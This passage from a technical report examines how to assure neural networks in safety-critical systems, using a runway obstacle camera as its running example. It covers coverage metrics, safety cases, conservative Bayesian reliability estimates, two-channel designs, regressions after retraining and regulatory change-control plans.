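*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) both report that coverage correlates only weakly with robustness. Results are mixed on whether coverage correlates with errors. In *NPC* (2022), neuron and k-multisection coverage rose as the researchers put more naturally occurring errors into a test set, but not always when the errors were adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool the network. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues cite three studies in which neuron and layer criteria had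 no significant correlation with the number of wrong outputs or faults a test set revealed.

A larger test set reaches more neurons and contains more failures, so size can also make coverage and failures rise together even if coverage has no value of its own. Yuan and colleagues found signs of this in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021). They added random noise to 100 images to make as many copies as there were images in the full test set. On most of the older coverage criteria, the noisy copies scored about as high as the full set, and ten times as many copies scored higher.

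### Predicting faults for one network at a time

TEASMA is an attempt to make the scores useful despite these problems. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues want to predict the fault detection rate, the share of a network's known faults that a test set would reveal. They fit a separate prediction for each network:

1. Draw many subsets of the training set.
2. Calculate an adequacy score and the fault detection rate for each subset.
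3. Fit a curve that relates the two.
4. Calculate the score of a new test set and read the predicted rate, with a range of likely values, from the curve.

They tried this with seven image classifiers and six collections of images, including ImageNet. The experiments took about 40 days of computing. All the scores they studied were strongly related to fault detection, but for most networks the relationship was far from linear, and its shape varied widely. The same score could therefore indicate a thorough test set for one network and a poor one for another.

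| Score | Lowest R² between predicted and actual rates | Typical error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.94 | 9 percentage points |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.90 | 17 points |
| Input distribution coverage | 0.90 | 18 points |

An R² of 1 would mean that the predicted and actual rates lie exactly on a straight line. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did not give accurate predictions. The mutants came from altering trained networks, a method critics had considered unrealistic. Its success here is useful to teams that can't retrain hundreds of copies.

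TEASMA is the best evidence that an adequacy score can predict fault detection, and it helps a team decide whether a test set is worth labelling. But the prediction covers only faults like those in the training set. If the runway team has no pictures of snow, the curve and the predicted rate don't reflect any faults that snow would reveal. A very accurate network also makes few mistakes on its training images, so the team might have too few known faults to fit a curve.

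The fault detection rate does not give a pfd either. A test set might reveal 90% of known faults while the remaining 10% cause most of the failures in service.

### Is fault detection the right standard?

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that researchers have been judging coverage by the wrong standard. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug runs less code than a full set of tests that all pass. A test set of only unusual cases could similarly find many faults and have low coverage. On this view, a good test set includes common, borderline, unusual and adversarial inputs, and coverage is a way to check that spread. They add that adversarial examples are a narrow standard for faults, since a network in normal use has to get ordinary and borderline inputs right.

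This is a fair objection to experiments based on the assumption that adding adversarial examples should always raise coverage sharply. It also undermines much of the original case for coverage. Pei and colleagues had compared testing with low neuron coverage to testing ordinary software with low code coverage, which is unlikely to find many errors. If coverage and fault detection can move in opposite directions, a team can't conclude from a high score that few faults remain.

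Kim and colleagues criticize NLC, a newer criterion that Yuan and colleagues designed to avoid thresholds. Some of these critics had worked on rival measures, including surprise adequacy. NLC adds up how much the neurons in each layer vary across the tests, separately and together. For a single neuron, it is the variance. If two tests give outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the score falls even though the team has tested more.

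Yuan and colleagues proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the outputs of 5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't tell from its score how much remains to be tested.

### Coverage in language models

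Most of this work concerns image classifiers, but *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of seven coverage criteria on language models, including BERT, GPT-2, T5 and Llama 2. The researchers measured coverage on 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then added one of two groups of 5,000 copies with small changes, such as spelling mistakes. The changes left the model's answer the same in the first group and made it wrong in the second. If coverage responds to errors, the second group should raise it by much more than the first.

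The table shows the increase in percentage points for two types of model.

| Criterion | GPT-2 and Llama type: harmless changes | GPT-2 and Llama type: errors | BERT type: harmless changes | BERT type: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| K-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 |

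In models of the GPT-2 and Llama type, neuron coverage rose about twice as much for errors as for harmless changes, but elsewhere in the table the difference was small. Across all criteria and models, the paper gives the average extra increase as 0.32% in one place and 0.28% in another. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so they are probably real, but they are too small to help find errors. Using coverage to guide the search for new failures produced only 3% or 5% more, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right.

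The criteria did better as measures of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets of slightly altered copies of a few texts, and expected the originals to score highest. The scores followed the expected order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on tasks where the model writes text. Test sets that included two categories also usually scored higher than sets of the same size with one.

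The expected order comes from the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. Kim and colleagues dispute that order because copies that look alike to a person can produce very different activity inside a network. The test with two categories avoids this objection because it uses no altered copies. But a team can check whether its test set includes every category just by counting the labels.

### What a high score supports

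Neuron coverage doesn't depend on whether the network's answers are right. In the toy network, the inputs (0, −1) and (0, 1) give 100% coverage even if both outputs are wrong. A high score therefore means that the tests drove the neurons into most of the states that the criterion counts. Testers need an oracle to judge whether the network behaves correctly in those states, and they still don't know whether it would behave correctly on other inputs that activate the same neurons.

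A low score is more useful, because it shows that the tests left out some of the counted states. Even then, the team may not know how to fix the gap. If neuron 4,117 never exceeded 0.75, the team can't tell from that which runway to photograph, and the neuron may be almost impossible to activate. When Pei and colleagues aimed for 100% coverage, they excluded whole layers because some of the neurons in them were very hard to activate. It is much easier to act on an untested combination of conditions, such as rain at dusk with a deer on the runway.

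None of these studies establishes a score at which a team can safely stop looking for faults. A mutation score with a curve fitted to the network being tested comes closest, but it is limited by the training data.

Coverage scores play no part in calculating a failure rate. If the runway team draws 20,000 approaches at random and counts 12 failures, it can claim a pfd below 0.001 with 95% confidence, even if those approaches activated only 40% of the neurons. This confidence limit would be invalid if the team had chosen the approaches to raise coverage, even to 100%. The team should therefore search for faults with one set of images and keep a separate random set for estimating the failure rate.

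## How are process and test evidence combined into one decision?

The runway team has its development records and a failure count, and the authority must now approve or refuse the network. In many industries, the applicant must write down the reasoning from the evidence to that decision. This document, called a safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulation requires one for nuclear plants.

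### A safety case for the runway network

Dong and colleagues offer a template for arguing that a system containing a neural network is safe, built around the cell-based reliability model that some of them proposed in 2021. The template starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe. That claim is too vague to test, so they replace it with the claim that the system meets its safety requirements. They justify this replacement with a side-claim that a system meeting those requirements would be safe enough. They then divide the requirements among the components until each claim is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly.

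A short case for the runway network could rest on five such claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the hazards | A hazard analysis that pilots have reviewed | Nobody has forgotten a hazard |
| The network is wrong on at most one approach in 1,000 | 2,995 test approaches without a failure | The approaches are independent, correctly labelled and typical of the airline's flights |
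| The test images were new to the network | Records of how the team divided its data, and a search for near copies | The search would have found them |
| The aircraft runs the network that the team tested | Version control and a comparison of scores on both computers | The comparison images include the difficult cases |
| The camera withdraws its report outside its operational design domain | Tests in snow and heavy fog | The detector also recognises conditions that nobody tested |

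The table shows how process and test evidence depend on each other. If an auditor finds near copies of training images in the test set, the third claim fails, and the perfect score no longer supports the second claim. Even if the evidence supports every claim in the table, some doubts remain, such as whether the labellers overlooked small drones.

Dong and colleagues split the task of finding objects in images into four parts: recognising an object, locating it, doing so in time and keeping track of it. They develop the argument only for recognition. They count only the first image in which an object appears, because later images of the same object would not be independent tests. They also turn each assumption of their reliability model into a side-claim that needs justification.

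### How much confidence can the argument carry?

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that safety cases have served traditional systems well but had been seen "floundering" on autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Its method keeps the structure of claims and evidence and adds a deliberate search for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false. One defeater for the runway case is that the team photographed all its trucks at a single airfield. The team has to answer it, perhaps with pictures of trucks at other airfields, or record it as a remaining risk.

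The aim is indefeasible confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby's term in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) for confidence that no further credible information would overturn the conclusion. They assess it by checking the logic, estimating probabilities, looking for counterarguments and examining the remaining risks. Their 2022 paper, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argues that no single measurement can express how much confidence a case deserves.

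For example, suppose an assessor in the runway case is 95% sure of each of the five claims. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all five are true is 77%. It could be as low as 75% or as high as 95%, depending on how much the doubts overlap, which the assessor probably can't tell. A longer argument would widen the range. With 20 claims, it would run from 0% to 95%.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a newer way to calculate such probabilities, which treats claims differently depending on how independent and diverse they are. But Bloomfield and Rushby warned that an earlier version's absolute figures for high-level claims have little significance and are useful only for comparison, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). An assessor could use the figures to find which of the five doubts is most worth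 reducing, but the authority shouldn't treat a score of 77% as grounds for approving the camera.

### From confidence to a failure rate

A probability that the argument is right is also different from a probability that the camera fails. Bloomfield (2024) connects the two with a simple formula:

expected pfd = confidence × claimed pfd + (1 − confidence) × highest pfd if the claim is wrong

Suppose the development process makes the assessor 90% confident that the network's pfd is at most 0.0005, half the target of 0.001. If nothing is known about the other 10%, the network might fail every time in that case, so the expected pfd could be as high as about 0.1. If the assessor can rule out a pfd above 0.01, the expected pfd is at most 0.00145, which still misses the target. The result depends almost entirely on how high the pfd could be if the 0.0005 claim is wrong, and tests are a good way to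 limit that.

Bayes' theorem can combine the process claim with the test results, but it normally requires a prior that covers every possible probability of failure on demand (pfd), which nobody can derive from development records. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which has a weaker requirement. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, updates every prior consistent with that statement, and reports the worst result.

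For the runway network, the statement is "90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005". The worst prior places the whole 90% at exactly 0.0005, where a good network is least likely to pass a long test. It places the other 10% just above 0.001, where an inadequate network is most likely to pass. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the claimed pfd and p₀ the target, then after n approaches without a failure:

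confidence that pfd ≤ p₀ = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ]

The table gives the number of failure-free approaches that would bring this confidence to 95%.

| Prior confidence in the claim | Claim: pfd at most 1 in 2,000 | Claim: pfd at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,885 | 3,270 |
| 70% | 4,192 | 2,329 |
| 90% | 1,494 | 830 |

The classical test needs 2,995 approaches, and strong process evidence can cut that number by half or more. Weak process evidence makes the test longer than the classical one, because the combined calculation gives the probability that this particular network meets its target. That is harder to establish than the classical 95% confidence, which describes only how often the method errs.

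The process claim also has to be stricter than the requirement. If the required pfd is at most 0.001 and the assessor is 90% confident that the network meets it, the worst-case prior puts 90% of the probability at 0.001 and 10% just above it. Testing can't distinguish between these two values, so the confidence stays at 90% however many approaches the network completes.

The worst prior depends on the question. For the chance of a wrong report on the next approach, it places the doubtful 10% at a pfd of about 0.0012. That is high enough to raise the expected pfd noticeably but low enough that the network has a fair chance of passing the test. After 1,494 approaches without a failure, the expected pfd is at most about 0.00053, whereas before the tests it could have been 0.1.

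In 2020, Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied this kind of inference to self-driving cars to improve on Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a death. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that the cars' death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The formula, with miles in place of approaches, then requires about 76 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers.

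The saving of nearly 200 million miles comes from the 90%, and the method doesn't supply that number. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the study of cars, which one of them also worked on, did not discuss where the prior knowledge would come from. They add that such knowledge is quite hard to gather for neural networks, and suggest using their own reliability model as a source. The prior would then rest on test evidence, and the team could not count the same tests again in the update. An authority that accepts "90%" because of a good audit is therefore relying on the auditor's judgement.

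### When more successes lower confidence

These calculations assume that the test approaches are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that a conservative assessor doesn't have to assume this and can include any doubt about independence in the prior.

Suppose the runway assessor keeps the 90% claim but allows a 1% chance that the test approaches are so alike that the network gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. The worst-case prior assigns all of this 1% to cases where the network misses its target. Confidence that the network meets its target then peaks at just under 94% after about 2,200 approaches and falls to 38% after 10,000, even though the network has made no mistakes.

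A network with a pfd of 0.0005 has less than a 1% chance of completing 10,000 independent approaches without a failure. But if the 10,000 approaches are effectively one approach repeated, even an inadequate network has a 99.9% chance of completing them all without a failure. The longer a failure-free run gets, the more it looks as if the approaches are repeating one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this can make testing futile when the other evidence is weak.

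Part of the fall comes from the pessimistic prior, which assumes a pfd of at least one in 2,000. Evidence for a much lower pfd would delay the fall. More tests of the same sort would not reduce the 1%, but the team could reduce it directly by showing from its flight records that the approaches come from different airports, days and seasons.

### A complex channel backed by a simple one

Engineers can add a second device, or channel, so that the system is safe if either one works, instead of demanding more evidence about the network. They can't multiply the two failure rates, because a situation that is difficult for one channel is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which a multiplication is valid. Channel A is complex and certain to have faults, while channel B, which they call "possibly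 perfect", is so simple, and its developers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may have none.

Let pfdA be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and pnpB the probability that B is not perfect. Then:

chance that both fail ≤ pfdA × pnpB

If B is perfect, it never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect. The formula conservatively assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The multiplication requires only that A's failure on a given demand be independent of whether B contains a fault. This is much easier to accept than independence between A's and B's failures, because whether B contains a fault is already fixed before the demand arrives.

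For the runway, channel B could be a receiver for the position signals that aircraft and airport vehicles send, with a few lines of code that report "not clear" if any position lies on the runway. The pilots go around if either channel reports "not clear". If the camera misses one such vehicle in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the receiver has any fault, the chance that both miss it is at most 1 in 100,000. Testing the system as a whole to that standard would take about 300,000 approaches.

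But the receiver can be perfect only for obstacles that carry a transmitter. For anything else, such as a deer, the airline still depends on the camera. The arrangement also makes false alarms more common, because either channel can cause one.

The values of pfdA and pnpB are also uncertain, and doubts about them may be linked. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the requirements behind both channels are sound. If they are sound, pfdA is 0.0005 and pnpB is 1%. If they are unsound, the figures are 0.01 and 50%. Multiplying the averages gives a system pfd of about 0.00009, but the correct expected value is about 0.0005, about six times as high. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address a version of this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, where B need only be "quasi-perfect", with a pfd so small that its difference from zero hardly matters.

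*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* estimates pnpB from how earlier products of the same kind performed. This approach could work for short programs from an experienced team. An image classifier is known to make errors, so it can serve as channel A but not as channel B.

### Are safety nets a two-channel design?

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues proposed safety nets for collision avoidance, which also pair a network with something simple, a stored table of corrections for the network's wrong answers. The finished networks gave the right advice at 99.65% of the points in the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones. With the corrections added, the two systems take up about 5 and 223 megabytes respectively, while the original table needs at least 4 gigabytes.

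Littlewood and Rushby's formula doesn't apply here, because the network and the corrections come from the same table of right answers. If that table contains a wrong turn, the network learns it, the comparison finds no error, and the aircraft follows the advice. The safety net works without a failure rate for the network, but all the remaining doubt is about the original table, the code that looks up the answers, and encounters that lie between the stored points.

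The last of these is substantial. The system moves each real encounter to the nearest stored point. The horizontal table has 41 bearings for the other aircraft, spaced 9 degrees apart on average, so the bearing the system uses can be off by about 4.5 degrees. An earlier safety net by other researchers avoided this by proving that the network's advice was consistent across whole ranges of inputs, though only for a reduced problem with fixed speeds. Christensen and colleagues argue that their design meets EASA's demand for a generalisation bound because the network's remaining error is zero by construction. That is true at the stored points, but they leave the space between those points to future work, and they note that the full version of the horizontal system would have roughly 10,000 times as many states.

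### From a hazard to a requirement on the network

All of these methods compare the network with an acceptable failure rate. Safety engineers can set that rate using a fault tree, in which they work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and give each failure a share of the permitted probability.

Suppose the authority accepts one landing on an occupied runway per two billion approaches. If the runway is occupied on one approach in 2,000, and pilots overlook the obstacle one time in 1,000, the camera may miss one obstacle in 1,000, since 1/2,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is one in two billion. This assumes that pilots and camera fail independently. If half of the pilots' misses happen in fog, and the camera misses one obstacle in ten in fog, the accident rate is about 50 times too high, even if the camera still misses one in 1,000 on average.

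Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, extends such a derivation to individual images. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A missing warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also watching for signs. Aviation rules allow minor failures once in 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree limits the component containing the network to two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

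The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If m is the chance of a miss on one image, and the images are independent:

chance of missing the sign = Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ

At m = 0.124, this comes to the permitted 0.0002. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives 0.00005. The network may therefore miss one image in ten while the component still meets its stricter limit.

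Pai acknowledges that twelve images of the same sign are not independent. Suppose glare hides the sign completely on 1% of approaches, and the network misses 9% of images on the rest. The network still meets its limit of one missed image in ten, but the component misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times its limit of two in 10,000. Pai replies that he uses the formula only to set requirements, which engineers must then verify with realistic, dependent images. Assurance therefore depends mostly on verifying the requirement for the whole component. Showing that the component misses fewer signs than its limit would take about 15,000 taxi operations without a failure, and tests on single images can't replace those operations.

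Choosing the rate at the top of the tree is a value judgement, and regulators use different principles to make it. Dong and colleagues list several, including the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. A camera that misses as many obstacles as pilots do could satisfy the French rule, but the British rule would still require the supplier to fit a better lens if it prevented enough accidents to justify its cost.

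### Should an authority fix the rate before any test?

Levy and Perl object that current AI laws require developers to control risk without stating how much risk is acceptable. They propose that, before testing begins, a public authority set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as noise or glare, that the system must withstand. The developer then uses RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability, and the system passes if that limit is no higher than the authority's figure. They compare choosing the acceptable probability to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate.

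Fixing the maximum failure rate in advance prevents a supplier from choosing a target to suit the test results. If the runway network fails on 17 of 20,000 approaches, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.13%. A supplier who could choose the target afterwards might announce that the network had met a target of 0.15%. Anyone can also repeat the test against a published figure, which isn't possible with a general promise of "appropriate" accuracy.

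Levy and Perl's example, a car's emergency braking camera, shows how much harder the second stage is. They adopt aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours and use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the test size. With scores that can range from 0 to 1, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for 99% confidence, even if noise never causes an error. A computer checking a billion images a second would need 73 years. They also compare a probability per image with a limit per hour, but at ten images a second, one failure in a billion images could mean one about every 28,000 hours. They present the example as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it.

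A more basic problem is that gRoMA excludes images the network gets wrong without noise, so a camera that misses one pedestrian in 100 on a clear day could pass. An authority could avoid this by keeping the first stage and replacing the second with a count of failures on random demands from the operational profile.

It would then also have to set the profile. Levy and Perl weight each disturbance by how often drivers meet it, so a developer who halves the assumed share of driving in glare can double the failure rate allowed in glare. They also warn that a badly chosen range of disturbances would produce certificates for the wrong thing.

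Even with an agreed profile, one failure rate can't suit every network that does the same job. In the runway example, the camera is allowed to miss one obstacle in 1,000 because pilots are looking too. If the airline removed the pilots, the same accident target would allow the camera only one miss in a million. An authority could set the accident rate in advance and let each applicant derive the failure rate for its own network, but it would then have to check every fault tree, including its assumptions about what the pilots will see.

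## Does the evidence still hold after the network is retrained?

A year after the authority approves the runway camera, the airline adds six airports to its timetable, and the team retrains the network with pictures of them. In the original test, the old network was wrong on 6 of 20,000 approaches, so its pfd is at most 0.059% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the old network, because retraining changes the weights throughout. The team expects the new network to be better because it has learned from more data, and would like to use the old result as part of the evidence instead of starting again.

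### Reversals between versions

An update can raise average accuracy and still break things that used to work. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an image a negative flip if the old network classified it correctly and the new one does not. A positive flip is the reverse. As shares of all images, the two account for the whole change in the error rate:

new error rate = old error rate − positive flip rate + negative flip rate

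Replacing the ImageNet classifier ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 lowered the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%, but 4.89% of images flipped from right to wrong. The new network must therefore have corrected 9.28% of images, so it made about one new mistake for every two it fixed. Training ResNet-18 a second time on the same data left the error rate almost unchanged, at 30.29%, but 6.44% of images went from right to wrong. Flips also occurred when training started from the old weights.

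Later studies found the same thing in other kinds of update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) reports that after new categories were added to an ImageNet classifier, its error rate on the original categories rose from 25.55% to 28.40%, and 9.15% of the images in those categories went from correctly to incorrectly classified. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of language models. In each of five updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, the old model had solved between 121 and 296 programming problems, and the new model failed between 17 and 40 of them. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that an update can also make a network less robust on inputs where the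 old one was robust.

Suppose the new runway network makes four errors on the 20,000 test approaches, where the old one made six. It has corrected five of the old errors and introduced three new ones. If all three are at an airport with 300 of the test approaches, the failure rate there has risen from zero to 1%, ten times the limit, and the pilots who land there have learned to trust the camera. The drop from six errors to four is also weak evidence that the new network is better. If the two networks were equally good, a split of five to three or better in favor of the new one would still occur 36% of the time.

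Developers can reduce flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalized the new network when its outputs differed from the old network's, and weighted the penalty six times as heavily on images the old network had classified correctly. This cut the flips between the two ResNet-18 networks from 6.44% to 2.35%, but the error rate rose slightly, to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks in each version cut the flips to 1.70%, but takes 16 times as much computation.

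Flips are harder to spot in service. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, including the new model's confidence, and none worked best on every task. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly helped in only one of the three cases they highlight, because the old model also gets some of those requests wrong.

### Comparing two versions directly

The easiest check is to run the new network on the 20,000 labelled images. The result gives a valid confidence limit unless the team retrained in response to the six failures.

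In that case, the team can run both networks on recorded approaches that nobody has labelled or used in training. It then labels only the approaches where the two networks' reports differ, and exactly one network is right on each of these.

Suppose the old and new networks disagree on 40 of 100,000 recorded approaches, and the labels show that 25 of these are corrections and 15 are negative flips. The 95% upper limit on the negative flip rate is 0.023%. The new pfd can't exceed the old pfd plus the negative flip rate, so it is at most 0.059% + 0.023% = 0.082%, which is within the target. This bound holds with 90% confidence, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being too low.

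The team has used 40 labels to carry the old result over to the new network, but only for the old airports, because the original test contained no approaches to the six new ones. The team has to count failures at the new airports from scratch.

### How much is a belief in improvement worth?

Sometimes an assessor can't compare two versions directly and has only general reasons for thinking that the new one is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much confidence in the new system the old one's record can then support. Before the new system has passed any tests, the record supports very little. Even if the old pfd is known to be 0.001, an assessor who is 90% sure that the new one is no higher has to accept an expected pfd of up to about 0.1 because, as in Bloomfield's formula, a worse system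 might fail every time.

A few tests are enough to change this. The table shows the highest expected pfd for the new network, calculated with their method for an assessor who is 99% sure that the old network's pfd is at most 0.001.

| Approaches without a failure | 50% sure the new network is no worse | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 |
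| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

However long the test, the figure never falls below 0.001, because nothing the assessor has stated rules out a pfd of exactly 0.001 for both the old network and the new one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this floor disappears if the old system may be perfect, but nobody could claim that for an image classifier. To get below 0.001, the assessor would need stronger evidence about the old network, such as a smaller upper bound on its pfd.

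The old record also helps mostly while the retrained network has flown few approaches. An assessor who ignored it and used a uniform prior would have an expected pfd of 0.083 after ten failure-free approaches, but about 0.001 after 1,000.

The runway team's target is 95% confidence that the new network's pfd is at most 0.001, not a limit on its expected pfd. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old pfd is at most 0.0005 and 90% sure that the new network is no worse. The assessor must then be at least 89% sure that the new pfd is at most 0.0005. Under conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the worst prior consistent with such a statement, the team needs 1,707 approaches without a failure to reach its target. If the assessor is only 50% sure that the new network is no worse, the team needs 5,965, about twice as many as in the classical test.

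In an example by Littlewood and colleagues, with numbers chosen for illustration, supporting a claimed pfd of 0.000114 takes 100,000 tests given 90% confidence in the improvement, while the classical formula requires 40,394. The comparison is uneven because the first claim is about the expected pfd and the second is an upper limit at 99% confidence.

### A prior that looks cautious

Suppose an assessor is certain that the new network is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that starting from the old network's probability distribution and updating it with the new test results is optimistic, even though it seems cautious.

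Suppose the old pfd is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. If the assessor uses these two values as the prior for the new network, 1,000 approaches without a failure practically rule out 0.01, and the expected pfd is 0.0001. But a new network that is no worse than 0.01 could also have a pfd of 0.0014, which would give it about a one-in-four chance of passing the test. Allowing for that possibility raises the expected pfd to almost 0.0004.

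For ordinary bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% confidence in an improvement would be cautious, since programmers usually improve a program when they correct it. The analogy with retraining is weak, because a bug fix may change only a few lines, while retraining can alter the network's response to any image. The side-by-side comparison is a better basis for confidence. If the assessor starts with a uniform prior for the share of changes that are corrections, 25 corrections out of 40 changes give about 94% confidence that the new network is better on the recorded mix of approaches.

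The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system is used in a new setting that engineers believe is no more demanding. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which engineers reused on Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that conditions on the new rocket would be no more demanding.

### Controllers that learn in flight

Some networks change while they are working. In the F-15 design that Jacklin and colleagues describe, a neural network adds its own commands to those of a conventional controller, to help the pilot fly the aircraft after damage or the failure of a control surface. Learning algorithms of this kind keep adjusting their parameters:

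new value = old value + learning gain × learning error

The learning error is usually the difference between the sensor measurements and the algorithm's predictions. The gain sets the size of each correction, and choosing it is difficult. In a simple case where each update multiplies the error by (1 − g), a gain g of 0.5 halves the error every time. A gain of 2.5 multiplies it by −1.5, so each correction overshoots by more than the last. On an aircraft, this could cause wild control movements.

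Engineers can sometimes rule out such instability by Lyapunov's method, in which they find a quantity that behaves like energy and show that it never increases. In the simple case, the squared error is such a quantity if g is between 0 and 2. Jacklin and colleagues note that the method is hard to apply to realistic aircraft. When it does work, it shows that the errors stay within some limit, but not how large that limit is or how long the system takes to reach it. The time matters because a damaged aircraft may need useful learning within a few seconds.

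Learning can also settle on the wrong answer. The result depends on the starting values, and a system that restarts in mid-flight can't always use the same ones. Smooth flight also causes problems, because the control commands barely change. The algorithm then learns mostly from sensor noise, and its estimates may shrink towards zero. Engineers can switch learning off at that point or deliberately disturb the controls, but these fixes are hard to verify.

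For these reasons, NASA relied heavily on simulation and also developed an in-flight monitor, the Confidence Tool, which calculates the variance of the network's output while the network is learning. A small variance suggests that the output is reliable, and the system can use the result to stop or restart learning. The tool can't distinguish the best solution from a merely local one, so it may report high confidence in a network that has found a poor solution.

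The ED-324 draft and EASA's guidance both exclude networks that learn in service. One obstacle is that DO-178B certification required software to behave in service as it had in verification tests, whereas a learning controller is supposed to change. Failure counts are also hard to use, because if the weights change after every flight, no version completes more than one flight. Engineers could instead test the learning algorithm and its starting weights as a single product, counting each whole flight as one demand. But the operational profile would then have to include everything the network might have learned on earlier flights.

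An older technique, gain scheduling, provides some adaptation without learning. Engineers work out controller settings for different flight conditions in advance and can verify every setting on the ground. In flight, the computer selects among them according to speed and altitude. The technique may fail in conditions nobody anticipated, and handling those conditions is the main reason for wanting a controller that learns.

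### Approving changes in advance

American regulators apply a similar idea to medical devices. Under a predetermined change control plan, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises later changes to a device's AI as part of the original marketing application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes and the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and should assess their impact.

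The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application, though Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that some changes still require one. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023, a final version in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance creates no legally enforceable duties.

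The FDA approves such a plan before the new weights exist, so its approval covers a process and a test. A similar plan for the runway camera might let the team add pictures from new airports but not change the network's architecture or add snow to its operational design domain. Each new version would have to pass a test on fresh approaches and stay below a limit on negative flips.

The plan would also have to allow for repeated attempts, because each new version is another chance for an inadequate network to pass by luck. If the team retrains every month, keeping the chance of such a pass at 5% over the whole year would take 5,478 approaches without a failure for each version, instead of 2,995.

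The airline's fleet of 100 aircraft flies that many in just over nine days, so the team could update the network monthly. If the target were one failure in 100,000, the same test would take about two and a half years, and the team would have to retrain much less often or find another source of evidence.

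## Can these methods be applied to large language models and agents?

The airline that bought the runway camera now wants a second system to read passengers' emails, answer their questions and change their bookings. Its core is a large language model, a neural network that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment. A program around the model lets it search and change the booking system. This makes the system an agent, which means it works through a task in many steps and uses tools to do so.

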